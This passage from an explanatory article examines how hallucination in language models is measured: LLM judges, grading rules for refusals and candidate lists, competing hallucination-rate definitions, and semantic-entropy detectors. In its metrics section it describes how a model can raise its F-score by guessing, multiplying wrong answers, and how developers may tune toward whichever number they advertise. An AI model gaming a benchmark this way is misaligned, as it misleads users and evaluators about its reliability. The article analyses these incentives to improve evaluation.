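A judge can also make the same factual error as the model it grades. The risk is greatest when the judge has no reference answer to check against. Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label their training data as factual or hallucinated, and then to score the trained models. Their paper lists this scoring separately from its reference-based tests, so the judge presumably relied on its own knowledge. If GPT-4o-mini treats a myth as fact, it can label the myth as factual in the training data and then give the trained model a high score for repeating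 it.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, provide a check that doesn't depend on this judge. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on one of the benchmark's multiple-choice measures. Its hallucination rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 7.2% to 0.8%. The tests cover different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the improvement was real and that the judge's figures may overstate it.

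Finally, replacing the judge can change the scores even when the models being tested haven't changed. The first version of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The second uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with a modified prompt. On the 320 responses with human labels, the old judges accepted 86% on average and the new ones 70%, calculated from the published precision and recall. People accepted 79%, so the old judges were too lenient and the new ones are too strict.

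A reader comparing scores across the two versions could mistake this 16-point drop for a decline in factuality. Benchmark makers can prevent that by naming the exact version of the judge, as Haas and colleagues do, and by keeping the responses as well as the scores. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a judge model, benchmark makers can then grade the stored responses with both the old judge and its replacement while both are available.

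## Grading refusals, hedges and lists of candidates

A model that doesn't know an answer, or isn't sure of it, can still respond in several ways. The rule for grading these responses can move a hallucination rate by tens of points, even if the grader applies the rule perfectly. Four kinds of response need separate treatment:

- A refusal gives no answer: "I don't know."
- A hedge that commits gives an answer and adds some doubt: "Probably Peking, but I'd have to check."
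- A candidate list names several answers without choosing one: "Peking or Nanjing."
- A denial claims that the question has no answer: "Beijing has never had another name."

The table applies three judge prompts to such responses, again with "Peking" as the reference answer for Beijing's former name. The prompts are the original SimpleQA prompt by Wei and colleagues, its revision by Haas and colleagues, and a prompt from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for estimating how uncertain a model is. The table shows the grades that the prompts' wording and examples imply, though a real judge might not always follow the prompts.

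| Response | Original SimpleQA | Revised SimpleQA | Goloburda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Refused |
| "Probably Peking, but I'd have to check" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably Nanjing, but I'd have to check" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "Peking or Nanjing" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "Most likely Peking, possibly Nanjing" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
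| "Beijing has never had another name" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Under all three prompts, the grader ignores expressed doubt when the model commits to a single answer. This stops a model from avoiding a wrong mark by adding "I think", but it also gives no credit for a warning that might help a user. Evaluators can measure these warnings separately. Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, then compared the confidence with how often the guesses were right. The models consistently overstated their confidence, though the larger ones did so less.

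Refusals can contain errors too. Under both SimpleQA prompts, a response that doesn't name Obama's children counts as not attempted if it says he has two, but as incorrect if it says he has three.

### Lists of candidates

Haas and colleagues wanted to stop models from gaining by listing many guesses, so their judge grades a list only if the response settles on one candidate as the more likely answer.

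Under its written rules, the original prompt didn't give credit for such lists either. But it allowed "hedging and guessing" as long as the response included the reference answer and nothing incorrect, which made it easier for a judge to accept a list. The revision makes the rule clearer, and it also reduces the penalty for a list, which used to score the same as a wrong answer and now scores the same as a refusal.

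Joining names with "or" rather than "and" can change the grade. Under the revised prompt, "Peking or Nanjing" counts as not attempted, but "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect as a list of Obama's children because it asserts all three names.

The revised prompt is unclear about how to grade a list of candidates that omits the right answer, such as "Nanjing or Xi'an" when the reference is Peking. The response doesn't commit to one candidate, which points to "not attempted", but that grade also requires that nothing in the response contradict the reference, and this list does. The prompt's only example of an uncommitted list includes the right answer. "Incorrect" seems the better grade, since the model has narrowed the answer down to two cities and both are wrong. Adding an example of such a list to the prompt would remove the ambiguity.

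Goloburda and colleagues use a stricter judge, which marks a list incorrect unless every candidate on it is correct. When a question has several valid answers, such as one that asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a correct response can name one or more of them. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of the sampled responses to single-answer questions and 99.3% of those to multi-answer questions. These figures are probably weak evidence of how well the judge grades lists, because the models were told to give only a short answer and may have produced few lists.

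The revised SimpleQA rule is a fairer way to grade lists that include the right answer when measuring hallucination rates. "Peking or Nanjing" isn't a false statement, and it is more informative to a user than "I don't know". A separate label for lists would be better still, because readers could then see whether a model had started listing candidates instead of refusing.

### Denials

Denials are harder to grade because some are claims about the world and others are only about what the model could find. The revised SimpleQA prompt marks "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect, but marks a response as not attempted if it reports finding no information about his children.

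The response that *Severance* never specifies exactly how long the character worked in his department fits neither description well. Haas and colleagues want it graded as not attempted, which is reasonable because it doesn't give the user a wrong number. But if the show does give the number, the response makes a false claim, and a user who believes it will stop looking. A hallucination rate that counts such responses as not attempted will therefore miss some false statements.

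Declining to answer can also be the right response. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions that nobody could answer without more information, such as one about the officially recognised language "mainly spoken in that region" of India, with no region named. For these, the judge counts a refusal or a request for clarification as correct and any definite answer as incorrect. Three of the five models, including GPT-4.1, answered all 539, and no model asked for clarification on more than 3.5%. The prompt had told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence, which may partly explain these results. With a grading prompt written for ordinary questions, the judge would have marked the few correct responses as "refused", so a benchmark that mixes both types of question needs to identify each question's type for the judge.

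### The same answers, three hallucination rates

The treatment of refusals matters most when models differ in how often they refuse. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the full set right. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% and got 55.3% right. These are the three common hallucination rates for both models and three others, calculated from the accuracies and attempt rates that Haas and colleagues report:

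| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong over all | Wrong over attempted | Everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 45.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 32.0% | 75.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

(The original results label the unattempted share "hedged". It includes plain refusals and leaves out hedges that commit to an answer.)

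Depending on how hallucination is defined, Claude Opus 4 hallucinates less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, about as often, or nearly twice as often. Dividing wrong answers by all questions also gives GPT-5 Nano a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Nano got only a tenth of the questions right and was wrong on three quarters of those it attempted.

The counts are a better basis for choosing between Opus and Gemini. Per 100 questions, Gemini gives about 36 more right answers than Opus and 27 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about a drug dose certainly does that much harm, but a wrong answer to a trivia question probably doesn't.

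Dividing wrong answers by attempted answers compares the models on different questions. Opus attempted a third of the set, presumably the questions that were easier for it, and still got only 54% of them right. Gemini attempted nearly the whole set and got 56% right. A fairer comparison would grade Gemini on only the questions that Opus attempted.

### Current models

Model rankings in 2026 still depend on how the score is defined. The October version of AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54, although it was right on only about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. These two percentages are inferred from its net score and its hallucination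 rate of 11%, which the benchmark defines as wrong answers divided by all responses not graded correct.

| Model | Correct | Wrong over all | Wrong over right plus wrong | Everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 32% |

Carbon has the lower hallucination rate by the first two definitions and Fable by the third. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Carbon, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

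The questions differ from those in SimpleQA Verified, so the levels aren't comparable. But Carbon seems much better at refusing the questions it would get wrong than Claude Opus 4, which refused most questions and still got almost half of its attempts wrong. When AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero.

How often a model refuses to answer can also change between versions. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's 50% hallucination rate to its tendency to answer even when uncertain.

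That may well be the reason, but the AA-Omniscience rate also rises when a model replaces refusals with correct answers. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers and refuses 10 questions, for a rate of 50%. If it then answers five of the refused questions correctly, the rate rises to 10/15, or 67%, even though the model still gives only 10 wrong answers. A higher rate after an update therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less truthful.

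### When a guess raises the F-score

A metric's treatment of refusals also determines when a model should guess. To derive the F-score's threshold of half the current score, let *c* be the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted. Accuracy is *c* and accuracy given attempted is *c*/*a*, so their harmonic mean is:

- F = 2 / (1/*c* + *a*/*c*) = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

Now suppose the model guesses on a further share *e* of the questions, which it would otherwise have refused, and each guess has a chance *p* of being right. On average, the new score is:

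- new F = 2(*c* + *pe*) / (1 + *a* + *e*)

The guesses add 2*pe* to the numerator and *e* to the denominator. Adding to both parts of a fraction raises it if the ratio of the additions, here 2*p*, is greater than the fraction itself. The guesses therefore help if 2*p* > F, or:

- *p* > F/2

The threshold was 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for Claude Opus 4.

If Opus had guessed on every question it refused and been right on 20% of those, its accuracy would have risen from 19.2% to 32.1%. Its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, even though its wrong answers would have roughly quadrupled, from 16.3% to 67.9% of all questions.

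Other metrics have different thresholds:

| Metric | Chance of being right above which a guess helps |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, or everything not correct | 0% |
| F-score | Half the F-score |
| Net score | 50% |
| Wrong over attempted | The model's accuracy given attempted |
| Wrong over all | A guess never helps |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | A guess never helps |

Publishing an F-score next to a hallucination rate can also reward opposite behaviour when a model could list several candidates. Suppose a model graded under the revised SimpleQA prompt finds Peking and Nanjing equally likely. Picking one gives it a 50% chance of being right, which is above the F-score threshold for any model without a perfect score, so it should pick one to raise its F-score. To keep its hallucination rate down, it should name both. Model developers will presumably favour whichever number they advertise.

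### Telling models to guess

Few benchmarks include the scoring rule for refusals in the prompt. One model may then decline questions it could have answered while another guesses at everything, so a difference in their accuracies can reflect how often they refuse as well as their knowledge.

Refusals limited the accuracy Epoch AI could measure in its own runs of SimpleQA Verified. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's accuracy therefore couldn't have exceeded 18%, even if it could have answered more of the questions correctly.

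In August 2026, Epoch AI started adding a short instruction to each question. It begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. It also tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". Epoch AI chose the wording with the testing group Generality Labs, after trying nine candidate instructions and the question alone on 12 models. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

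The instruction suits Epoch AI's metric, plain accuracy, which scores a wrong answer the same as a refusal. It therefore makes sense to tell the model that wrong guesses aren't penalized. Asking for a single guess also discourages lists of candidates. The resulting score is a better estimate of the model's knowledge than one that depends on how often it declines to answer.

But these runs don't measure how often a model makes things up in ordinary use. If a model attempts nearly every question, all three hallucination rates come to about 100% minus accuracy. Haiku was wrong on at most 18% of the questions when it was free to decline. With the instruction, it will be wrong on many more because it is following the prompt. To measure a hallucination rate, an evaluator should use the bare question or a prompt that states a real penalty for errors. The evaluator should always report the prompt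 with the score, since Epoch AI's new results for cautious models are not comparable with those of Haas and colleagues.

### Truthful but uninformative

TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark, originally had the most generous grading rule for refusals. A response counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was truthful. This rule makes sense if the aim is to measure false statements, but a model that gave this reply to every question would have had a perfect truthfulness score.

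A model that always declined to answer would score 100% on truthfulness in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA therefore also scores whether a response is informative, meaning that it offers information relevant to the question, and reports the share of responses that are both truthful and informative. The model that always declined would score 0% on this combined measure.

The same pair of scores works reasonably well for SimpleQA Verified. If refusals count as truthful, Claude Opus 4 was truthful on 83.7% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56.4%. On short factual questions, a response that is both truthful and informative is roughly one that the grader marks correct, so Claude would be both on about 19% of the questions and Gemini on about 55%. Neither score is enough alone, which is a good reason to publish both instead of merging them into an F-score.

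The rule is now mostly of historical interest. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of TruthfulQA that the benchmark's makers recommend as the default. In this version, the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions, so there are no refusals to grade.

A weakness of this format is that surface features of the answers can help identify the correct ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and how often the answers contain negations and hedging words. Without seeing the questions, it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations, but only to 68.0% without the measure of hedging.

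Negation is a strong cue partly because questions about misconceptions often call for a negative answer. A grader for these questions therefore can't treat every denial as a failure to answer.

### Opposite labels for the same refusal

Researchers who build hallucination detectors, which try to predict whether a model's answer is false, also have to decide how to label refusals. Most need a yes-or-no label for every response, and they don't all label refusals the same way.

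*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates existing detectors, uses a judge that labels each response "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", then counts refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a detector on some language models and tests it on others, instead labels a response truthful if it either matches the reference or explicitly abstains. The first rule would count 80.8% of Claude Opus 4's responses on SimpleQA Verified as hallucinations, and the second would count 16.3%.

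Each label suits a different use. A detector meant to warn users about false statements shouldn't flag "I don't know", so the label in *CHORD* is better for that purpose. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes another use, finding a factually correct response when one exists. A refusal doesn't help with that, so the paper groups refusals with hallucinations. Releasing the data with refusals as a third label would let other researchers apply either rule.

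The choice matters little if refusals are rare. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* checks for refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "don't know", "cannot" and "unable", and finds them in only a small proportion. The paper treats this as a slight overestimate because the phrases also appear in real answers, including one about a song called "Can't Hold Me Down". But a phrase search can miss refusals. None of the paper's seven phrases appears in the *Severance* response, so the search would have counted it as an ordinary answer.

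## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

The graders discussed so far need a reference answer, but most questions people ask a model don't have one on file. Semantic entropy, a popular form of clustering by meaning, instead measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If they vary a lot, the model is probably guessing. Researchers use the measure mainly to flag individual answers as likely hallucinations. It still requires a rule for deciding whether two of the model's answers are equivalent, so it has many of the same grading problems.

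*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined it and made it widely known.

### The algorithm

One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998". The method treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other:

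1. Sample several answers, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

To compare answers, Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues mostly prompted GPT-3.5 to do the same. Both groups gave their model the question along with the answers.

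Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model's answer falls in group *c*, estimated by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in that group and dividing by the total for all the samples. Then:

- semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers share one meaning, and 2.30 if ten equally probable answers all differ in meaning. Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so a discrete version sets *p*(*c*) to the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

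The 2023 and 2024 papers estimate the entropy differently. Kuhn and colleagues average −ln *p*(*c*) over the groups with equal weight, while the later paper weights each group by its probability, as in the formula above. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first estimate is 1.20 and the second is 0.33.

### Ten answers about the capital of France

Suppose a model answers the question ten times, with "Paris" four times, "Paris, France" three times, "It is Paris" once and "Lyon" twice. Using the discrete version:

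- grouped by string: −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.28
- grouped by meaning: −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

More than half of the first figure comes from differences in wording. A system that warns users whenever the entropy exceeds 0.6 would warn them here only if it grouped answers by string.

The outcome depends on the entailment model, though. There are other towns called Paris, so a model that ignores the question might classify "Paris" as not entailing "Paris, France". The groups would then have five, three and two members, and the entropy would be 1.03. This would trigger the warning again, even though the answers mean the same thing.

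### The original results

Both papers measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. (The figure also depends on how the evaluator decided which answers were wrong.)

Kuhn and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for an entropy that ignores meaning and adjusts for length. The answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79, so most of semantic entropy's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from the number of different answers.

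The gain was larger in the 2024 paper. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Kuhn and colleagues also checked the grouping by hand, and their classifier agreed with human labels on about 93% of 300 samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of 300 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. At a temperature of 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% because many of the sampled answers were nonsense. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best detection. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, but they are less accurate and harder to group.

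### Dates, detail and the order of the samples

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of grouping that is too strict. They asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, which was also the reference answer. The method put the full dates and the years in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination. Whether to treat a year and a full date as the same answer is a policy choice, which was left here to the entailment test.

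For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which requires only that one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other. To see how this changes the result, suppose ten samples contain "1 October 1998" five times, "1998" three times and "5 November 1998" twice:

| Test | First answer sampled | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Any | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
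| Looser | "5 November 1998" | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| Looser | "1 October 1998" | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Looser | "1998" | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the strict test triggers a warning, and the looser one does so only if the model gives the November date first. The order matters because the looser relation isn't transitive. "1998" matches both full dates, but they don't match each other. The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, so the first member determines what else can join.

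Strict entailment is transitive, but a classifier's judgments of it may not be, because classifiers make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might therefore depend on the order in which answers are compared. They saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the output, probably because short trivia answers are usually either clearly the same or clearly different in meaning.

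Other researchers have changed the grouping step to deal with this. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) links every pair of answers that a language model considers similar, then treats each connected set as a group. The order no longer matters, but one vague answer can put two contradictory ones in the same group. In the example above, "1998" would connect all ten answers into one group, so the entropy would always be 0. *HEDGE* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about images, also merges chains of matching answers, but adds a filter for contradictions. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which finds groups from the whole pattern of pairwise judgments, so a single wrong judgment should affect the result less.

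### Short answers and long answers

Entailment models are trained mostly on complete sentences, but answers to factual questions are often single words or phrases. The word "Paris" alone is not a claim, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless the model's input also includes the question.

Including the question doesn't fully solve the problem. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports a test on 1,000 pairs, each made up of the shortest and longest correct answers a model gave to one question. An entailment model should have scored these pairs close to 1, but its average score was 0.29. The longer answer usually adds a detail, such as the year a book came out, so the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one.

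Long answers are even harder to group by meaning, because two paragraphs about the same person rarely contain exactly the same facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each paragraph into separate claims. In their test on 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, a language model extracted 150 claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was the questions, which sometimes did not address the relevant part of the claim.

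*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares several grouping methods with a person's grouping of ordinary answers from GPT-4o-mini to questions that have more than one right answer. When the person found several meanings among the answers, an entailment classifier matched the person's grouping on 85% of pairs of answers, and an LLM prompted to judge entailment matched it on 84%. Ten samples make 45 pairs, so at these rates about seven pairs per question would be grouped wrongly.

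The same comparison includes grouping by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The evaluator has to choose how close two embeddings must be to count as a match. Raising the allowed distance from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced agreement with the person from 82% to 66%.

A sample of ten answers tends to miss rare ones, which makes the entropy too low, while splitting equivalent answers into separate groups makes it too high. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible average entropy doesn't show that the answers were grouped correctly.

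### Graded similarity

Some newer methods avoid a yes-or-no decision about each pair. In kernel language entropy, each pair of answers gets a weight *W* according to how strongly they agree. In one version, each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The method then takes these steps:

1. Add up each answer's weights and place the sums on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
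2. Compute *L* = *D* − *W*, which describes how closely the answers are connected.
3. Compute *K* = exp(−*tL*), where *t* controls how far similarity spreads through the network of answers, and scale *K* so that its diagonal sums to 1.
4. Compute the entropy −Σ λ ln λ over the eigenvalues λ of *K*, which are numbers that summarise its structure.

Related answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" can then count as partly similar. Ordinary semantic entropy is the special case in which any two answers are treated as either in the same group or completely unrelated.

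*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* ranks 11 uncertainty measures by how well they detect wrong answers from five open models. Kernel language entropy ranked in the top three, and ordinary semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Another method in the top three estimates the number of distinct meanings from graded entailment scores, so the advantage may come more from not assigning each answer to a single group than from the exact formula.

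Entropy over the exact wording ranked third or fourth, ahead of semantic entropy. This reverses the original finding. Perhaps the newer models in this test vary their wording less, so grouping by meaning has less to correct and its mistakes matter more.

### Changing only the comparison

*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) points out that the calculation is purely numerical once the entailment model has labelled the pairs. Any mistake in the labels therefore carries through to the score.

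*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* measures how much this matters by replacing only the pairwise comparison and leaving the rest of each method alone. The replacement is a small model that reads the question with each answer and learns to place correct answers close together and incorrect ones further away. These are the average AUROCs over 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images:

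| Method | Entailment model | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |

A better method of comparing sampled answers raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.116. Keeping the old method but replacing semantic entropy with kernel language entropy raised AUROC by only 0.067, and this advantage shrank to 0.030 when both measures used the better method. On TriviaQA alone, the better method raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.577, little better than guessing, to 0.840.

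This is good evidence that the equivalence test is the weak point, but the conditions were difficult for entailment models. The prompts set no limit on the length or form of the answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence. The new comparison also depends on reference answers, because an LLM judge used them to label the comparison's training examples, although these examples came from a different dataset.

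The choice of similarity threshold still affects the score with the trained comparison. Discrete semantic entropy scored 0.656 when two answers needed a similarity of 0.3 to be grouped together, and 0.751 when they needed 0.7. The paper uses 0.5 for its main results to avoid tuning on the test questions. *HEDGE* instead tunes its similarity threshold automatically to maximise AUROC. This requires labelled answers, and would inflate the method's score if they came from the test set.

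Semantic entropy scores are therefore hard to compare across papers. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for a version that uses a different entailment model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, replaces the usual entailment model because it didn't run on the benchmark's software. At a minimum, a paper should name the model that compares the answers, state whether that model is given the question, and report the threshold and the number of samples.

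### The same false answer every time

If a model answers "Madrid" all ten times when asked for the capital of France, the entropy is 0. A better equivalence test wouldn't help, since it would correctly put all ten answers in one group.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic reasoning errors and deliberate deception. Semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect other kinds of mistake, so they argue that confabulations made up much of the error in their tests. That seems reasonable for the models they tested, but the share could be quite different for models that have more knowledge or are trained to answer consistently.

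Reporting the share of high-entropy answers as a hallucination rate would therefore be a mistake. A model could reach 0% by repeating the same falsehoods, and an evaluator could get the same result by lowering the temperature until every sample was identical. Repeated refusals also produce low uncertainty scores, so in the biography test Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown".

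The method can also fail to distinguish support from contradiction when it is applied to a single claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version that samples 25 responses and groups them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 supported it. An evaluator using this version should also check which group the responses fall into.

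### Questions with several right answers

The opposite error occurs when a model knows several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. Out of 20 responses, six name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and two are wrong. If the two wrong responses agree, the entropy is 0.90. If the question had only one right answer and the other 18 responses all gave it, the entropy would be 0.33. The model is right 90% of the time in both cases, but a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the first.

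To measure the effect, they built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions come from shared templates, such as one that asks for a person who won a certain award between two years, and widening the range of years adds right answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy and the confidence derived from semantic entropy moved in opposite directions:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence from semantic entropy |
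|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 49.7% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 45.2% |

The effect was stronger in the larger of two Llama models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, confidence on a simpler measure of agreement between samples fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the right answers and so alternate among them. If so, the problem will probably get worse as models improve.

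Showing the model several candidate answers and asking whether its own answer is true largely avoids the drop in confidence. Confidence measured this way stayed at about 88% however many right answers a question had. But the model was right on only 48% of single-answer questions, so its confidence on those was much too high.

Wang and colleagues propose measuring a model's confidence by adding up the probabilities of its sampled answers instead of using only the most likely one. If a model gives two correct drugs a probability of 45% each, its confidence is 90%. They report better results on mixed sets of questions, with little loss on single-answer ones. But a model that gives two wrong answers 45% each would also get 90%, so the method makes disagreement between answers less useful as a sign of error.

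Goloburda and colleagues found a similar problem using matched questions that ask for the same facts in single-answer and multi-answer forms. They scored each uncertainty measure by how much accuracy improves as the least certain answers are removed, where 0 is no better than random removal and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on the multi-answer ones. All 16 measures did worse on the multi-answer questions, and asking the model to state its confidence dropped the most, from 0.61 to 0.26.

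Semantic entropy's score also fell, to 0.44, on a mix of single-answer questions and ones too vague to answer. A model can interpret a vague question the same way every time, which makes it look more certain than it should. As with LLM judges, an evaluator needs to identify each type of question and treat it separately.

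## Labelling answers to test hallucination detectors

An AUROC figure for semantic entropy depends on the grader as well as the detector. To test a detector, researchers have a model answer a set of questions, let the detector score each answer, and use a grader to label each answer right or wrong. AUROC is the chance that an answer labelled wrong scores higher than one labelled right. If the grader rejects a right answer, a low score for that answer reduces the detector's AUROC and a high score raises it.

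### Six detectors, two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much the labels matter. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without SQuAD's passages. The study labelled the answers once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then scored six detectors against both sets of labels:

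- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, on average.
- Length-normalised entropy averages a similar measure over ten sampled answers.
- Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning.
- EigenScore compares the model's internal activations across the sampled answers.
- eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the activations are for a single answer.

These are the AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, with answer length added as a seventh "detector":

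| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |
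| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

The study's headline result is a drop of up to 45.9%, which is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure, the ROUGE score, gives a drop of about 31%. The study uses both methods, so it gives eRank's average drop for Llama as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Neither calculation is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

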